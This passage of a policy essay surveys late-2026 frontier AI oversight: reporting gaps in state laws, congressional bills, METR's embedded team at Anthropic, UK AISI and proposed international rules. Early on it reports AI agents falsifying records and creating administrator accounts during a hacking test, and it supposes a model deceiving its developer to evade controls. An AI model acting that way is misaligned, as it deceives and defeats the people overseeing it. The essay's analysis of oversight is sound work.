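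If the model then attacked another company, the developer might not have to report it. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July agents falsified records and created administrator accounts, but they did so during a hacking test and hurt nobody. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the company had no duty to report the incident.

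New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but a company can't report an attack until it notices it, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the break-in. An annual audit in Illinois might examine the model, but the company could have replaced it several times by then. Under the accord, a developer could show the model to an outside auditor, but nobody could force it to.

US export controls are binding, and they forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026. But they govern who may receive a technology, and would not normally stop American staff from using a model in the United States. No rule in force in December clearly requires an outsider to test the hypothetical model or lets an official order the company to stop using it.

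### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would change this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could apply to an unreleased model, but the government would have to learn of the danger in time and show that it was imminent.

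Trahan has been reworking the bill since the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The pause would apply to models trained with more than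 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The pause would probably have stopped the example model during training.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors from both parties, is narrower. It would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. OpenAI could already do this in July, but it didn't know what its agents were doing, so a kill switch would have helped little without better monitoring.

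A 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing a condition of release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could also demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, which might let them examine an unreleased model.

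Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all agree, they will normally need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Obernolte's support therefore matters a good deal. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In early December, CityNews found no consensus on which ideas could pass, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

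### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had "employee-like access", the first step in Amodei's plan to slow development. The team has six people. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

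METR published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn, both on older terms, and the differences are easy to miss:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, 20 October | Only the internal version of the report | Could block the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
| Study of research speed, 5 November | Internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |
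| Embedded team, announced 15 October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Can't block publication, and can redact only limited categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the terms of the misalignment review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and describe their work as "relatively lightweight".

The embedded team's terms are clearly better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. But if Anthropic interprets "architecture" broadly enough to cover anything that explains how training works, it could still withhold much of what it removed from the November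 study.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

METR has some financial independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that AI companies provide access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. The access probably matters more than the tokens, because METR couldn't do this work without it. Mother Jones notes that the companies still decide whether to grant that access.

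Personal connections are a harder problem. During the study of research speed, Anthropic offered a job to one of the authors, who declined. METR says its updated conflict-of-interest policy would now require that author to step aside. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but in May METR disclosed "strong social ties" between some of its staff and people who work for AI companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board shortly after she and two colleagues published their study of the July attack.

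None of this shows that METR has softened its findings. METR writes that in May it publicly criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the survey had a small sample and because of how it framed the questions. In November it said Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. But outsiders can't tell what a less friendly evaluator would have looked for, or whether Anthropic would have let one in.

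Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagree about how much a team of six can achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomes it as a pilot but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. Krell is probably right that six people cannot carry out a full audit. They can still find serious problems if they choose well where to look, but if they report nothing on a subject, that would be little evidence that no problem exists.

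### What bank examiners have that METR lacks

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners work for a public authority that has a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change what it does, and the bank can't send them away. In the United States, senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they were responsible for. METR has no comparable legal powers or restrictions.

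METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings, while their reports are usually confidential. But unlike them, it can't order a company to do anything and has to rely on publicity, so redactions weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

To be independent, an inspector would need a legal right of access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. The developer also shouldn't make the final decision on redactions. A regulator could read the full report and decide which parts would do harm if published. SB 53 has a modest version of this safeguard, requiring developers to describe and justify each redaction in the documents they must publish and to keep the unredacted originals for five years.

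Inspections could be funded by a compulsory fee on all large developers, paid to a public body that assigns the inspectors, so that a company couldn't reward a lenient inspector with more work. Inspectors should hold no shares in the companies they assess, stay out of cases that involve close friends or family, and wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected. But few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those have worked at an AI company or know people who do. Strict rules on friendships might therefore exclude most of the best candidates, though a waiting period before taking a job would exclude far fewer.

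In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape control. Financial auditors can apply widely known rules, but AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement, which other researchers can check only if they see the evidence. Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants the evidence itself to be public.

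Developers have valid reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for redacting METR's study, and it also says that some information could help malicious actors. That concern is convincing for unrepaired security flaws, but much less so for an account of what an agent did in an incident. It would be reasonable to let inspectors and regulators see everything and to publish accounts of incidents and test results by default.

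### What governments can see

Britain's AISI is a public body that doesn't depend on developers for money, but it has no legal right to test their models. The Jakarta Post reports that it often gets access before launch. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials have told AI companies they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened to legislate if they don't get it. In October, Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi noted that AISI had regained access after losing it.

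AISI can at least warn ministers. In a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited on 30 November, it said AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports AISI's view that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Such warnings help hospitals and ministries prepare for attacks, but they don't allow Britain to make a developer wait, especially one based in California.

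Labour promised in its election manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that a bill should ban the pursuit of superintelligence and make AISI the regulator. AISI has the expertise, but companies might tell a regulator less than they tell a partner, so a new law would have to give it the right to demand the information they now share voluntarily.

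### Burnham's plan and the international talks

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "tipping point". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he proposed:

- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
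- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when it meets in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards much sooner, before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham, in his September speech to the United Nations, modelled his plan on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. The plan's main weakness is that principles bind companies only where governments turn them into law, and most of the leading developers are American. Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that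 the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

Timing is another weakness. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit. By then, at the rate AISI estimated in April, models would be completing hacking tasks eight times as long as today's. AISI's technical standards may be more useful than the compact, because regulators could adopt them without waiting for an agreement. The EU, for example, could use them to define "appropriate" access.

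Other efforts overlap with Burnham's. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, support an initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland. Britain did not join in September, although Burnham said his G20 plan would include proposals like Norway's. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, argued that Britain should have joined, and suggested it had held back partly to stay close to the United States and keep AISI's special access to American models. Business Standard reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework within a year, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight.

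The talks between the United States and China matter more, because those two countries have the strongest developers. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, they agreed in September on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported. The dialogue doesn't commit either country to inspection or limits, but neither is likely to accept them without such talks.

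### Self-policing, licensing or a treaty

The Trump administration's approach has the advantage of speed. Six companies signed the accord 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it in December 2025. The companies also know their models better than any official does, and OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026 though no law required it. But the accord doesn't keep a company that halts alone from falling behind its rivals.

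Opponents of licensing worry about giving officials the power to stop a technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason argues that such laws would slow developers down and weaken America's lead. A government might also refuse a licence for political reasons. These are good arguments for narrow grounds for refusal, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. They are weaker against inspection alone, which gives officials information without a veto.

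Licensing could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The current state laws partly avoid this by covering mainly developers with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would adjust its requirements to a company's revenue and resources. But the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most of the rules.

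Rules based on the number of training operations also go out of date. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, then after about two years a developer needs only 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 (3^2.1 ≈ 10), and the new model could fall below the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Letting an agency update the threshold itself would keep the rule more current but give officials more power.

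The strongest proposal is an international ban on developing superintelligence, which the LabourList article supports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares what the AI companies are doing to "playing Russian roulette". If he is right, rules on audits and incident reports are far too weak. But a ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built the system. The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and no existing test can safely establish whether a system has that ability.

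Inspection is easier to agree on, because people who disagree about the danger can still want to know what the models do. In the United States, lawmakers could start by giving inspectors a legal right to examine models that companies use only internally. That alone wouldn't slow developers down, but officials would no longer have to wait for a developer's own account of a dangerous model.
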